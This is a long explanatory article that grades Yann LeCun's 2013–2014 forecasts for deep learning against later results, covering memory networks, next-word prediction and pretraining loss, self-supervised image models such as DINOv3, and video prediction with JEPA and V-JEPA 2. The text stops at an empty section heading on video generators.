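# Yann LeCun's 2013–2014 forecasts for deep learning at Facebook, and how they turned out

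## What LeCun forecast in 2013 and 2014, and how it can be graded

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist, born near Paris in 1960, whose neural networks were among the first used commercially. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections instead of following rules written by a programmer. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, LeCun developed the convolutional network, which runs the same small pattern detectors over every part of an image. His group used it to build systems that read the amounts on bank cheques. LeCun told Piatetsky in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, published on the data-science site KDnuggets, that one of these systems was reading 10 to 20% of all cheques in the United States at some point in the late 1990s. He joined New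 York University (NYU) in 2003 and later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

On 9 December 2013 Facebook named LeCun head of a new laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). Lever reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) that it would have teams in New York, London and Menlo Park. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had already said that he wanted AI to make sense of everything people share on the site. In the announcement that Drobnis (2013) reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, LeCun said the lab's long-term goal was "major advances in Artificial Intelligence". He kept a part-time post at NYU. He stayed with Facebook, now called Meta, until late 2025.

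### What worked in 2013 and what did not

LeCun's field was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to learn their own representation of raw data. It had recently begun to outperform other methods. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a 2018 interview in which Hinton put the turning point for computer vision at 2012. The turning point for speech came in 2009, when two graduate students in Toronto showed that deep learning made a better speech recogniser.

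Nearly all of this was supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. To train a network to find dogs in photographs, for example, people first label thousands of photographs "dog" or "no dog". The network guesses, a program compares the guess with the label, and back-propagation traces the error back through the layers and slightly adjusts each connection to improve the next guess. Bengio, in Interalia Magazine's *Deep Learning*, compared supervised learning to raising a baby by telling it the right action for every muscle movement.

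In unsupervised learning, a network learns from photographs that nobody has labeled. One version, the auto-encoder, compresses each picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from the code. It can do this well only if the code captures regularities, such as edges or the texture of fur, so it ends up with a useful description of images. LeCun's NYU lab worked on auto-encoders. Another version trains the network to predict one part of the data from another, such as the next frame of a video from earlier frames. LeCun later called this self-supervised learning, but in 2013 and 2014 he used "unsupervised" for all of these methods.

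LeCun told Piatetsky that deep learning regained attention in 2006 and 2007 mainly through unsupervised pretraining, a first stage of learning without labels, followed by supervised tuning. A few years later, many practical systems skipped pretraining and used plain supervised back-propagation. They were "not very different" from the networks of the late 1980s, but they ran on much faster graphics processors and learned from millions of labelled examples. Some had 12 layers and billions of connections. Pretraining still helped where labels were scarce, as in his lab's 2013 work on spotting pedestrians, which had a small training set. LeCun's 2014 forecast that the future lay in unsupervised learning therefore went against the method that was producing most of the results.

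Language and video were well behind. As late as August 2015, MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* said deep learning "could finally" make real conversation with a computer possible. That same year, Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* reported that FAIR's video software could, in tests, tell baseball from softball and rafting from kayaking.

### The records and their dates

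Two Wired articles mark the start and end of the period. Cade Metz's interview "Facebook's 'Deep Learning' Guru Reveals the Future of AI" came out on 12 December 2013, three days after LeCun's appointment, although some citations date it to 2014. The second article, published on 9 December 2014, described an assistant that would watch over what people post. The Washington Times (2014) carried its main quotations the same day, and SiliconANGLE (2014) followed on 10 December.

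The text of the 2013 interview was not available, so the forecasts below come from other records of the same months. The fullest is a question-and-answer session that LeCun held on Reddit. The machine-learning blog FastML published a selection of his answers as *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. The selection dates the session to 15 May but gives no year. The year was 2014, since Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups*, posted on 16 May 2014, places the session "yesterday".

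The KDnuggets interview ran in two parts. The first is undated, but it came before *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), which is dated 20 February. Ball, who interviewed LeCun for NYU's Center for Data Science, did not date that conversation either. In it, LeCun says he is about to step down as the center's director, and he had done so by 20 February, so the conversation very probably took place in the ten weeks after his appointment at Facebook.

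The BBC's *Facebook offers solution to end drunken posts* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Facebook create the artificial conscience?* also describe the December 2014 assistant.

| No. | Forecast | Date | Source | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language understanding, video and "control/planning" are the next frontier for deep learning | 15 May 2014 | FastML | None |
| 2 | "The future is in unsupervised learning", for which few researchers think they have a good solution | 15 May 2014 | FastML | None, but making it work is a challenge for "the next several years" |
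| 3 | AI will understand content and people well enough to sort the flood of information that reaches Facebook's users | By 20 February 2014 | Piatetsky | "The next couple of years", in the question only |
| 4 | A "digital best friend" will stand between users and the digital world | Probably December 2013 to February 2014 | Ball | "A long time" |
| 5 | An assistant will warn users before an embarrassing post and flag photos of them that others upload; software will suggest hashtags | 9 December 2014 | The Washington Times, BBC | None |
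| 6 | Natural dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots will be machine learning's biggest applications | 15 May 2014 | FastML | "The coming decade", so May 2024 |
| 7 | Human-level AI is far away, and deep learning may hit a wall | Probably December 2013 to February 2014; 20 February 2014 | Ball, Piatetsky | None |

### How firmly he said it

Some of these forecasts are much firmer than others. LeCun did more than call language a frontier. Speech, handwriting and object recognition had all come to use systems that learn the whole task from raw input to final answer, and he said on Reddit that the same was "bound to happen" for language. That is a real prediction because someone could have disagreed with it in 2014.

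The forecast about unsupervised learning is harder to grade because LeCun presented it as a consensus ("everyone agrees"). He was roughly right about his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, called unsupervised learning "still a mystery" with great potential in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. LeCun therefore deserves less credit for the general idea than for the details he added. One area he listed as promising for newcomers was unsupervised learning of representations by "prediction-based methods for temporal/sequential signals", which means learning from text, sound or video by predicting parts of it. He also advised people to enlarge their networks until accuracy stopped improving, control the overfitting, and then "make it bigger still and pre-train it with unsupervised learning". He didn't claim to know how to do this well, and a year later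 he told Popular Science that researchers lacked even "a basic principle" to build on.

His statements about Facebook are vaguer, and their timing is unclear. Piatetsky asked what Facebook's AI would bring in the next couple of years. LeCun answered, without repeating the time limit, that progress would let the company understand text, images, video, speech and music, and that sorting information for people required an understanding of people "that only AI can provide". A week after his appointment, he had already given a slower timetable in The Daily Beast's *Facebook's Robot Philosopher King*: ad placement and messaging in the short term, analysis of images, video and audio in the medium term, and a better understanding of users only in the longer term. It would be unfair to hold him to two years for that last goal. The "digital best friend" is the most distant part of the same plan, an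 entity that knows your aspirations and interests and that you can, as he told Ball, "hide yourself behind".

Press reports made the December 2014 assistant sound closer to existing than LeCun did. The BBC wrote that Facebook "is working on software" to stop unflattering photos, and The Washington Times described it as telling a user's drunk face from the sober one. LeCun's quote begins "Imagine that you had an intelligent digital assistant", and he went on to describe it checking whether you really meant to share the picture with your mother and your boss. The Christian Science Monitor, which wrote that he "hopes to create" such a program, was closer to the quote. The accounts also differ on photos that other people upload. The Washington Times reported that Facebook was already working on a way to notify the person pictured, while the BBC wrote that the assistant "might" one day help with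 this. Only the hashtags seem to be a near-term plan, since the BBC called them the next stage.

The decade forecast is the one with a usable deadline. A Reddit user asked LeCun for the biggest applications of machine learning in the coming decade, and he named natural language understanding and natural dialogue systems, self-driving cars, and robots ("maintenance robots and such"). The user chose the timeframe, but LeCun answered the question as asked, so it is fair to grade his forecast by it.

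LeCun told Ball that machines as intelligent as humans were "far away, there's no question of this". To Piatetsky he compared research to driving in thick fog, where a new technique feels like an open highway but is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said this had happened to earlier methods, including neural networks, and that it "may happen" to deep learning "until we find something else". He thought that machines would eventually rival humans, but he doubted the singularity, the idea that progress will accelerate without limit, because growth that will later level off looks exponential at first. He has remained wary of such limits. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him calling large language models, the networks trained to predict text that power today's chatbots, a dead end.

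### How to grade them

Each forecast gets separate grades for direction, method and timing. The direction grade depends on whether research or products went where LeCun predicted. The method grade depends on whether they got there by the kind of learning he named, if he named one. The timing grade depends on whether it happened within a period he gave or accepted. Each grade is "met", "partly met", "not met" or "too vague". Several forecasts cover more than one thing, such as self-driving cars and dialogue systems, and "partly met" includes cases where only some of them arrived. Where LeCun set no deadline, direction and method are judged as of December 2026, and timing is graded "too vague".

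LeCun said on Reddit that unsupervised learning had four main uses: learning features, exploring data, compressing it and synthesising it. He said he was paying attention only to the first. Later language models learn their features by predicting text, and they also synthesise it. A grader could reasonably say that LeCun had the direction right and still argue about the method, so a single grade would leave out too much.

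Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose LeCun had put 90% on natural dialogue systems reaching 100 million users by May 2024. He would score 0.01 if they did and 0.81 if they didn't. At 60%, the scores would be 0.16 and 0.36. His statement fits either probability, and it also fits a threshold of one million users or a billion, so any score would depend mostly on the grader's assumptions.

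LeCun set his own deadline for one prediction, telling Piatetsky that in ten years "many top universities will have Data Science departments". It can be checked in February 2024, which makes it easier to grade than most of the forecasts in the table. But someone still has to decide how many universities count as "many" and which ones count as "top", and LeCun gave no probability to put into the formula.

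A tally such as "five out of seven" would not mean much, because the forecasts overlap. The digital best friend is close to being a more ambitious version of the assistant that warns about photos, and both need the progress in understanding content that LeCun forecast separately. If that progress had stalled, all three forecasts would have failed.

Some of LeCun's statements also expressed aims or hopes rather than predictions. When he called unsupervised learning a big challenge for the next several years, he was setting a research aim. If it had still not worked in 2020, that would not have contradicted him, because he had called it hard. His hopes for products are weak evidence for a different reason. Facebook could decline to build a photo warning because users would hate it or regulators would object (the BBC expected privacy advocates to demand that such services be opt-in), so its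 absence would be little evidence of whether he had judged the technology correctly. He was also recruiting for a new laboratory at the time, which gave him a reason to describe an exciting future. LeCun made much the same complaint about futurists, who he said "have an incentive to make bold predictions". His warnings about distance and brick walls ran against that incentive, so they are better evidence of what he expected, though they are among the hardest to grade.

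## Research results on learning from unlabelled text and images

LeCun's lab, FAIR, was among the first to test whether deep learning could handle language. In 2014 it built the memory network, a neural network with a separate store of facts that new data cannot overwrite. MIT Technology Review reported that one version read a much simplified plot of *The Lord of the Rings* and answered questions such as "Where was Frodo before Mount Doom?", although many of the names were new to it. LeCun recalled in TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) that DeepMind, Google's London lab, was working on a very similar idea and posted its paper three days after FAIR's.

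### Memory networks and the 20 toy tasks

You can't tell which skills a system has from a few right answers about Frodo. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, therefore wrote 20 small tests, usually called bAbI. A program simulates a world like that of an old text adventure game, typically with four characters, six places and three objects. It describes what happens in simple sentences, using a vocabulary of 150 words. Since it keeps track of where everything is, it can also print questions with correct answers.

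Each task tests a single skill, such as counting, negation or finding a route. In the second task, for example, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the system must work out where the football is. Each task had 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. The pass mark was 95%, which Weston and colleagues admitted was arbitrary.

A memory network answers the football question in three steps. It scores every stored sentence against the question and keeps the best match, the one about John picking up the football. It then scores the sentences against the question and that sentence together, and finds the one that places John in the playground. Finally, it ranks the possible answer words and picks "playground".

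| System | Average accuracy on the 20 tasks | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on short runs of words | 34% | Answers only |
| LSTM, a network that reads the story in order | 49% | Answers only |
| Original memory network | 75% | Answers and supporting sentences |
| Pipeline of existing grammar tools | 79% | Answers, supporting sentences and outside labelled data |
| Extended memory network | 93% | Answers and supporting sentences |

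The training data for the system that scored 93% also marked which sentences supported each answer, which Weston and colleagues called far stronger supervision than is "typically realistic". The score is therefore weaker support than it appears for LeCun's forecast that language would follow speech and images, with one system learning the whole task. The LSTM learned from the answers alone and finished 30 points behind the pipeline. FAIR's best early result on language thus used more labelling than usual, at a time when its director was saying that the future was unsupervised.

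The extended network also failed four tasks. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 examples was enough for lists and counting, but not for reasoning about positions or for finding routes, where the network had scored only 36% after the standard 1,000. Weston and colleagues thought those last two tasks needed a general search procedure.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues soon removed the extra labels in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015). The original network picks the single best sentence at each step, and back-propagation can't pass through such a hard choice. The new version takes a weighted sum of all the sentences, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, so back-propagation can use errors in the final answer to adjust how the network weighs them. *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017) judged the best of these models "reasonably close" to the ones with extra labels.

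Today's language models still use weighted look-up of this kind. They are built on the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the technologist James Manyika, LeCun describes the transformer as a stack of "associative memory modules". Researchers still use the toy tasks for narrow experiments, though *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) warns that the small vocabulary may limit how far results generalise.

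In 2015 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at NYU, told MIT Technology Review that carefully annotated data was fine for sorting images but that there might never be enough of it for language. He thought software would have to learn more like a toddler, without explicit instruction. He was right about the limits of annotation, but models could learn from ordinary text by predicting missing or upcoming words, with the text itself supplying the answers.

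### How predicting the next word works

Take the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove". A program gives the network the word "She" and compares its prediction with the real next word, "put". It then gives it "She put" and checks the prediction against "the", and so on. The seven words provide six exercises, and nobody has to write an answer key. (Real systems split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

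At each step the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The penalty, called the loss, depends only on the probability p that it gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ p

If the network gives "stove" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. At 0.25 it is 2 bits, and at 0.01 it is about 6.6 bits, so the loss grows rapidly as the probability approaches zero. Back-propagation then adjusts the connections so that "stove" would get a higher probability next time. Over billions of sentences, the network can keep lowering its loss only by learning whatever helps prediction, including grammar, facts and how people use kettles.

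Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the network has not trained on. If three words got probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.33 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.5, which means the predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among two and a half words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) works through the same calculation with natural logarithms, which most laboratories use. On that scale, 1 bit is 0.69 and 2 bits are 1.39.

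### From word vectors to GPT

Learning from unlabelled text already worked in a simple form when LeCun made his forecast. Google's Word2vec, from 2013, learned to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, by predicting words from their neighbours. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was the same as the difference between those for "husband" and "wife". LeCun now calls such results "hints" that learning without labels could work for text, though these networks were shallow.

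The deep versions arrived in 2018 with Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT. BERT hides some of the words in a passage and predicts them from the words on both sides. GPT models predict only the next word, so they can also write text by repeatedly picking a word from the prediction and adding it to the passage. Developers could then adapt either kind of model to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples than training from scratch would need. LeCun had described this two-stage method in 2014.

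Some scores from those years are now history, but they give an idea of the pace. The online textbook chapter *Evaluation* lists a perplexity of 19.9 for a mid-sized GPT-2, from 2019, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-3, from 2020, reached 1.92 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, after seeing a few examples. (The two tests are too different for a direct comparison.)

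LeCun's advice to make the network "bigger still" also held up. In 2020, according to the podcast CoRecursive, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable connections in the network). Developers could therefore estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it.

### Did deep learning hit a wall?

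A power law also means that each improvement of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power, so LeCun's worry about a brick wall is reasonable. The best evidence on it came out last month. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The table gives the main figures as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, with conversions into bits and into the typical probability of the right token.

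| OpenAI model | Loss (natural logarithm) | Bits per token | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 1 | 0.50 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of these models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. At the earlier pace, the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

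Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's pretraining in late 2025 could fairly have said that LeCun's wall had appeared. The loss then began to fall faster than a power law would predict if computing power had grown steadily. OpenAI must have greatly increased the resources behind pretraining, improved its methods or data, or both. The curve doesn't show which, and this is presumably why Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

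The curve itself is open to doubt, partly because the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not correct for that, and the newer tokens are longer and so harder to guess, the curve would look too flat in its slow middle years, but this wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published a curve for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it falls too.

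Models have also improved without much change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that scores at a given pretraining loss rise about half as fast as the best open-weight scores do overall. A good part of recent progress has therefore come from something other than learning without labels.

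LeCun had said only that deep learning "may" hit a wall "until we find something else". It seems generous to count reinforcement learning as that something else, because it is much older than his warning and here it trains the same deep networks, starting from the same pretraining. The specific fear that deep learning would stall as neural networks had before has not come true as of December 2026.

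He made a more testable version of the warning in 2020, when he told TNW that self-supervised learning faced its own obstacle, the ability to reason. He said that overcoming it could take one year or twenty, a range so wide that the forecast was unlikely to be wrong. It took about six years, at least in mathematics.

We can't judge the other half of the forecast, that human-level AI was far away, from a language model's loss. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than models as old as GPT-3. A model can beat people at the task it was trained on without matching them in general.

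### Images took longer

For about a decade, learning from labelled images worked better than learning from unlabelled ones. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which covers 1,000 types of object, was fully supervised. It included the right answer in its first five guesses about 85% of the time, more than 10 percentage points better than the runner-up. LeCun later told an NYU audience that such networks had cut error rates from as much as 35% to under 3%, in a lecture NYU Tandon reported in *“The Revolution Will Not be Supervised” Promises Facebook’s Yann LeCun*. In the same lecture, he called unsupervised learning "the dark matter of AI". At that point, nearly all the measured progress in vision had come from supervised learning.

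Researchers tried to repeat the success of text with images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts from the mid-2010s to train networks by having them predict the relative position of two patches, restore missing regions or add colour to black-and-white pictures. Meanwhile, Google scaled up supervised training to 300 million labelled images. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions from the web. Researchers call this weak supervision because the captions weren't written for training. According to *DINOv3*, DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, was the first label-free model to match or beat open versions of CLIP on a range of tasks.

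Its successor, DINOv3, has 6.7 billion parameters. During training, a "student" network receives different crops of a picture and learns to produce the same description as a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of itself. It also learns to match the teacher's description of patches hidden from it. In long runs, the descriptions of whole pictures kept improving, but those of individual patches got worse after about 200,000 steps.

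Gram anchoring fixes this by keeping the similarity between every pair of patches close to what it was at an earlier stage of training. It adds the loss ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖², where X_S contains the student's patch descriptions and X_G those of the earlier network. The individual descriptions can still change as long as the similarities between them stay about the same.

Siméoni and colleagues then froze the network and used its descriptions for standard tests. It scored 66.1 on COCO, which tests finding objects, and 63.0 on ADE20k, which tests marking out every region of a scene. Both results beat specialised systems whose developers had tuned the whole network for the task. It classified whole pictures about as well as the descendants of CLIP. DINOv3 has since become a standard point of comparison, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses it as a strong general-purpose baseline for ultrasound.

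Although the training used no labels, people's earlier choices about which pictures were worth collecting still shaped the result. Meta started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and used automatic clustering to cut them to 1.689 billion. The team then added pictures that resembled those in existing research collections, and one training batch in ten came from ImageNet alone, without its labels. In a shorter trial, a network trained on the unfiltered pool scored 70.1 on a test of recognising species, against 87.0 for one trained on the final mixture.

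Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP on 2 billion captioned images and image-only networks on the same images without the captions. They then tested both on 16 sets of questions about pictures, an area where CLIP had been ahead. CLIP largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters. The image-only networks kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size tried, and had a higher average score than CLIP from 5 billion upward. Larger networks did no better when trained on ImageNet alone, so size helped only with enough varied data. Both kinds of network had to pass their output to a language model to answer the questions, so the system as a whole still relied on text.

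### Is next-word prediction what LeCun meant?

Language models learn to predict text that nobody has labelled, which makes them unsupervised as LeCun used the term in 2014. He also named prediction on sequences as a promising area and advised people to enlarge their networks and pretrain them without labels, which is close to how OpenAI built GPT-3. LeCun accepts this classification, and told Manyika that he had advocated self-supervised learning for many years and had not expected its main success to be in language. He also groups BERT with denoising auto-encoders, which learn to repair damaged input. His NYU lab was working on auto-encoders when Facebook hired him.

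The best argument against crediting LeCun is that people wrote the text. A sentence, unlike a photograph, records something a person thought worth saying, in concepts that people had already worked out. Vision researchers call training on captions weakly supervised for this reason. But a caption describes a separate input, the picture, whereas a language model has only the text. If human authorship made learning supervised, then learning from recorded speech or music would be supervised too, and the term would lose most of its usefulness.

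LeCun's lack of interest in synthesis is more awkward, because generating text became the main use of these models, which he plainly didn't foresee. Even so, the features make the generated text worth reading. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

LeCun's forecast about unsupervised learning has proved right about the method for text and, since about 2023, for images as well. He deserves somewhat less credit for foreseeing where the method would work. He told Manyika that he "wasn't particularly interested" in language processing and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He had spent at least ten years trying to do the same with video, which he expected to teach machines how the physical world works, but this proved much harder.

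## Research results on learning from video

A language model can predict the next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability. LeCun told Manyika that this is easy with a finite number of words, but that nobody knows how to produce such a distribution over all possible video frames. A vocabulary might have 100,000 entries, while a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, each either black or white, can take about 10³⁰⁸ forms. In 2014 LeCun had named video as a frontier for deep learning and unsupervised learning as the field's future, so he most needed a way around this problem for video.

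### Why predicted video comes out blurred

The simplest approach is to have the network output a single frame and to penalise the squared difference from the real one. Suppose that a pixel will be 0 (black) or 1 (white) with equal chance, and that the network guesses g. The average penalty is:

½g² + ½(1 − g)² = g² − g + ½

If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average squared error of a guess g is smallest at g = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A guess of 0 or 1 would be exactly right half the time, but its average squared error is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards grey, which is never right. In a whole predicted frame, a ball that might roll left or right appears as two faint balls. Penalising the absolute difference helps only a little, because every guess from 0 to 1 then has the same average error of 0.5, so training does not push the network away from grey.

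Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, tried to remove the blur. They trained a second network to tell real continuations from generated ones, and trained the first to produce continuations that the second would classify as real. Two faint balls never appear in real video, so the second network can easily reject them. Training also penalised errors in the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps edges sharp.

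FAIR scored the moving parts of the predicted frames by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. A network trained on squared error alone scored 27.6, which was worse than repeating the last frame (28.6). Both remedies together raised the score to 31.5, and extra training on the same collection of clips raised it to 32.0. The predictions had become much sharper, but they did not clearly beat optical flow, which scored 31.6. Optical flow is an older technique that estimates how each part of the picture is moving and continues that motion, without representing objects.

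### Predicting a description instead of the pixels

LeCun's later answer was to stop predicting pixels. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an encoding of the missing video, meaning a list of numbers that describes it. The encoding can keep the path of a moving object and leave out the position of every leaf on a tree. Training on a clip has four steps:

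1. An encoder receives the clip with many small blocks missing and encodes what is left.
2. A predictor receives these encodings and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the encodings of those blocks.
3. A second encoder receives the complete clip and produces the encodings that the predictor should have given.
4. A program adds up the differences, and back-propagation adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce them.

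Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, whose team included LeCun, write the loss in essentially this form:

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the incomplete clip, y is the full one, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing positions. Ē is the second encoder, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The term sg, for "stop-gradient", means that back-propagation does not update Ē.

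This loss has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same encoding. The predictor is then always right and L is zero, but the network has learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by making Ē a slowly updated copy of E, like DINOv3's teacher, so that training can't reduce the loss by pulling the targets towards the predictions. This works in practice, though the loss doesn't rule out collapse. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports that further training of a video JEPA silently ruined its descriptions of individual patches, because the targets drifted. Tying the targets to the original network prevented this, much as Gram anchoring did for DINOv3.

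JEPA also doesn't completely solve the blur problem. Whether a car turns left or right is too important to leave out of the encoding, and a predictor that gives a single answer still has to compromise between the two. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variant that predicts a range of outcomes, but its developers have tested it only on toy problems.

### What V-JEPA 2 can do

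*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, the first video version of JEPA, and showed that predicting encodings alone was enough to train a useful video network. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues enlarged the network to a billion parameters and trained it on more than a million hours of internet video.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on labelled examples. On Something-Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what people do with objects from their movements, V-JEPA 2 was right 77.3% of the time. The best other model they tested in the same way, which had learned mainly from video paired with text, reached 69.7%. V-JEPA 2 also predicted what a cook would do one second later, with the right action among its first five guesses 39.7% of the time, against 27.6% for the best earlier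 system. It was slightly worse than the best caption-trained networks at recognising objects in still pictures. So for recognising movement, LeCun's forecast about unsupervised learning has come true, about a decade after he made it.

LeCun had also named "control/planning" as a frontier in 2014, and V-JEPA 2 provided some evidence there too. Assran and colleagues turned it into a world model, which predicts how actions will change a situation. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of the arm's movements. To plan, a program tests hundreds of possible movements in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted encoding is closest to the encoding of a picture of the goal. The arm makes that movement, and the program plans again.

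The team tested this model, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating recorded robot movements, and with a version of Nvidia's video generator Cosmos that they had adapted to the arm.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
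| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% |

Each lab ran only ten trials per task, so the percentages are rough, but V-JEPA 2-AC's lead at picking up and placing things is still too large to be due to chance. It did no better than Cosmos at grasping a box in the second lab. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with four minutes for Cosmos.

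The researchers also did part of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by giving the program pictures of the arm holding the object, the object near its destination, and the final goal. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Longer plans remain difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

### Does it understand physics?

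Developmental psychologists test infants by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Researchers test video networks similarly, but measure prediction error instead of looking time. They score a network as correct if its error is higher when a ball passes through a wall than when it bounces off.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that the larger version of V-JEPA got less than 0.3% of the pairs wrong on each of three groups of videos in IntPhys, the original test of this kind. But the scenes in IntPhys were very simple. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Bordes, Garrido and colleagues made a harder test with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that pass out of sight. Guessing scores 50% on this newer test.

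| | IntPhys 2 | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | not given |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images | 53.8% | not given |
| Cosmos | 49.4% | 85.4% |

These scores are on the high side, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

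A study from last month suggests that even the correct answers may not reflect physical understanding. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In some clips the ball stopped at platform height, and in others it kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the hole, but V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both cases. The error apparently depended on the movement, not on whether it was possible. With a single error cut-off for "impossible", the system was right 53.9% of the time and wrongly flagged about 69% of the normal clips.

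Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether a model's prediction error rises where the violation occurs. For a small V-JEPA trained on video from head cameras worn by young children, verdicts based on the whole picture differed from those based on the relevant spot in 28.7% of pairs early in training and about 11% by the end. But on tests of whether a moving object keeps its direction, all four V-JEPA models they tested, including a version of V-JEPA 2, scored below 50% by either method.

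Newer JEPAs have done better in simple simulations. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports consistently higher prediction errors when objects suddenly teleport, but only in three simple simulated environments. LeCun also co-wrote V-JEPA 2.1, which *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) lists as a March 2026 paper on finer-grained video features. Neither *LeWorldModel* nor V-JEPA 2.1 shows that a JEPA can understand physics in realistic scenes, as LeCun hoped learning from video would allow.

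### What video generators have learned

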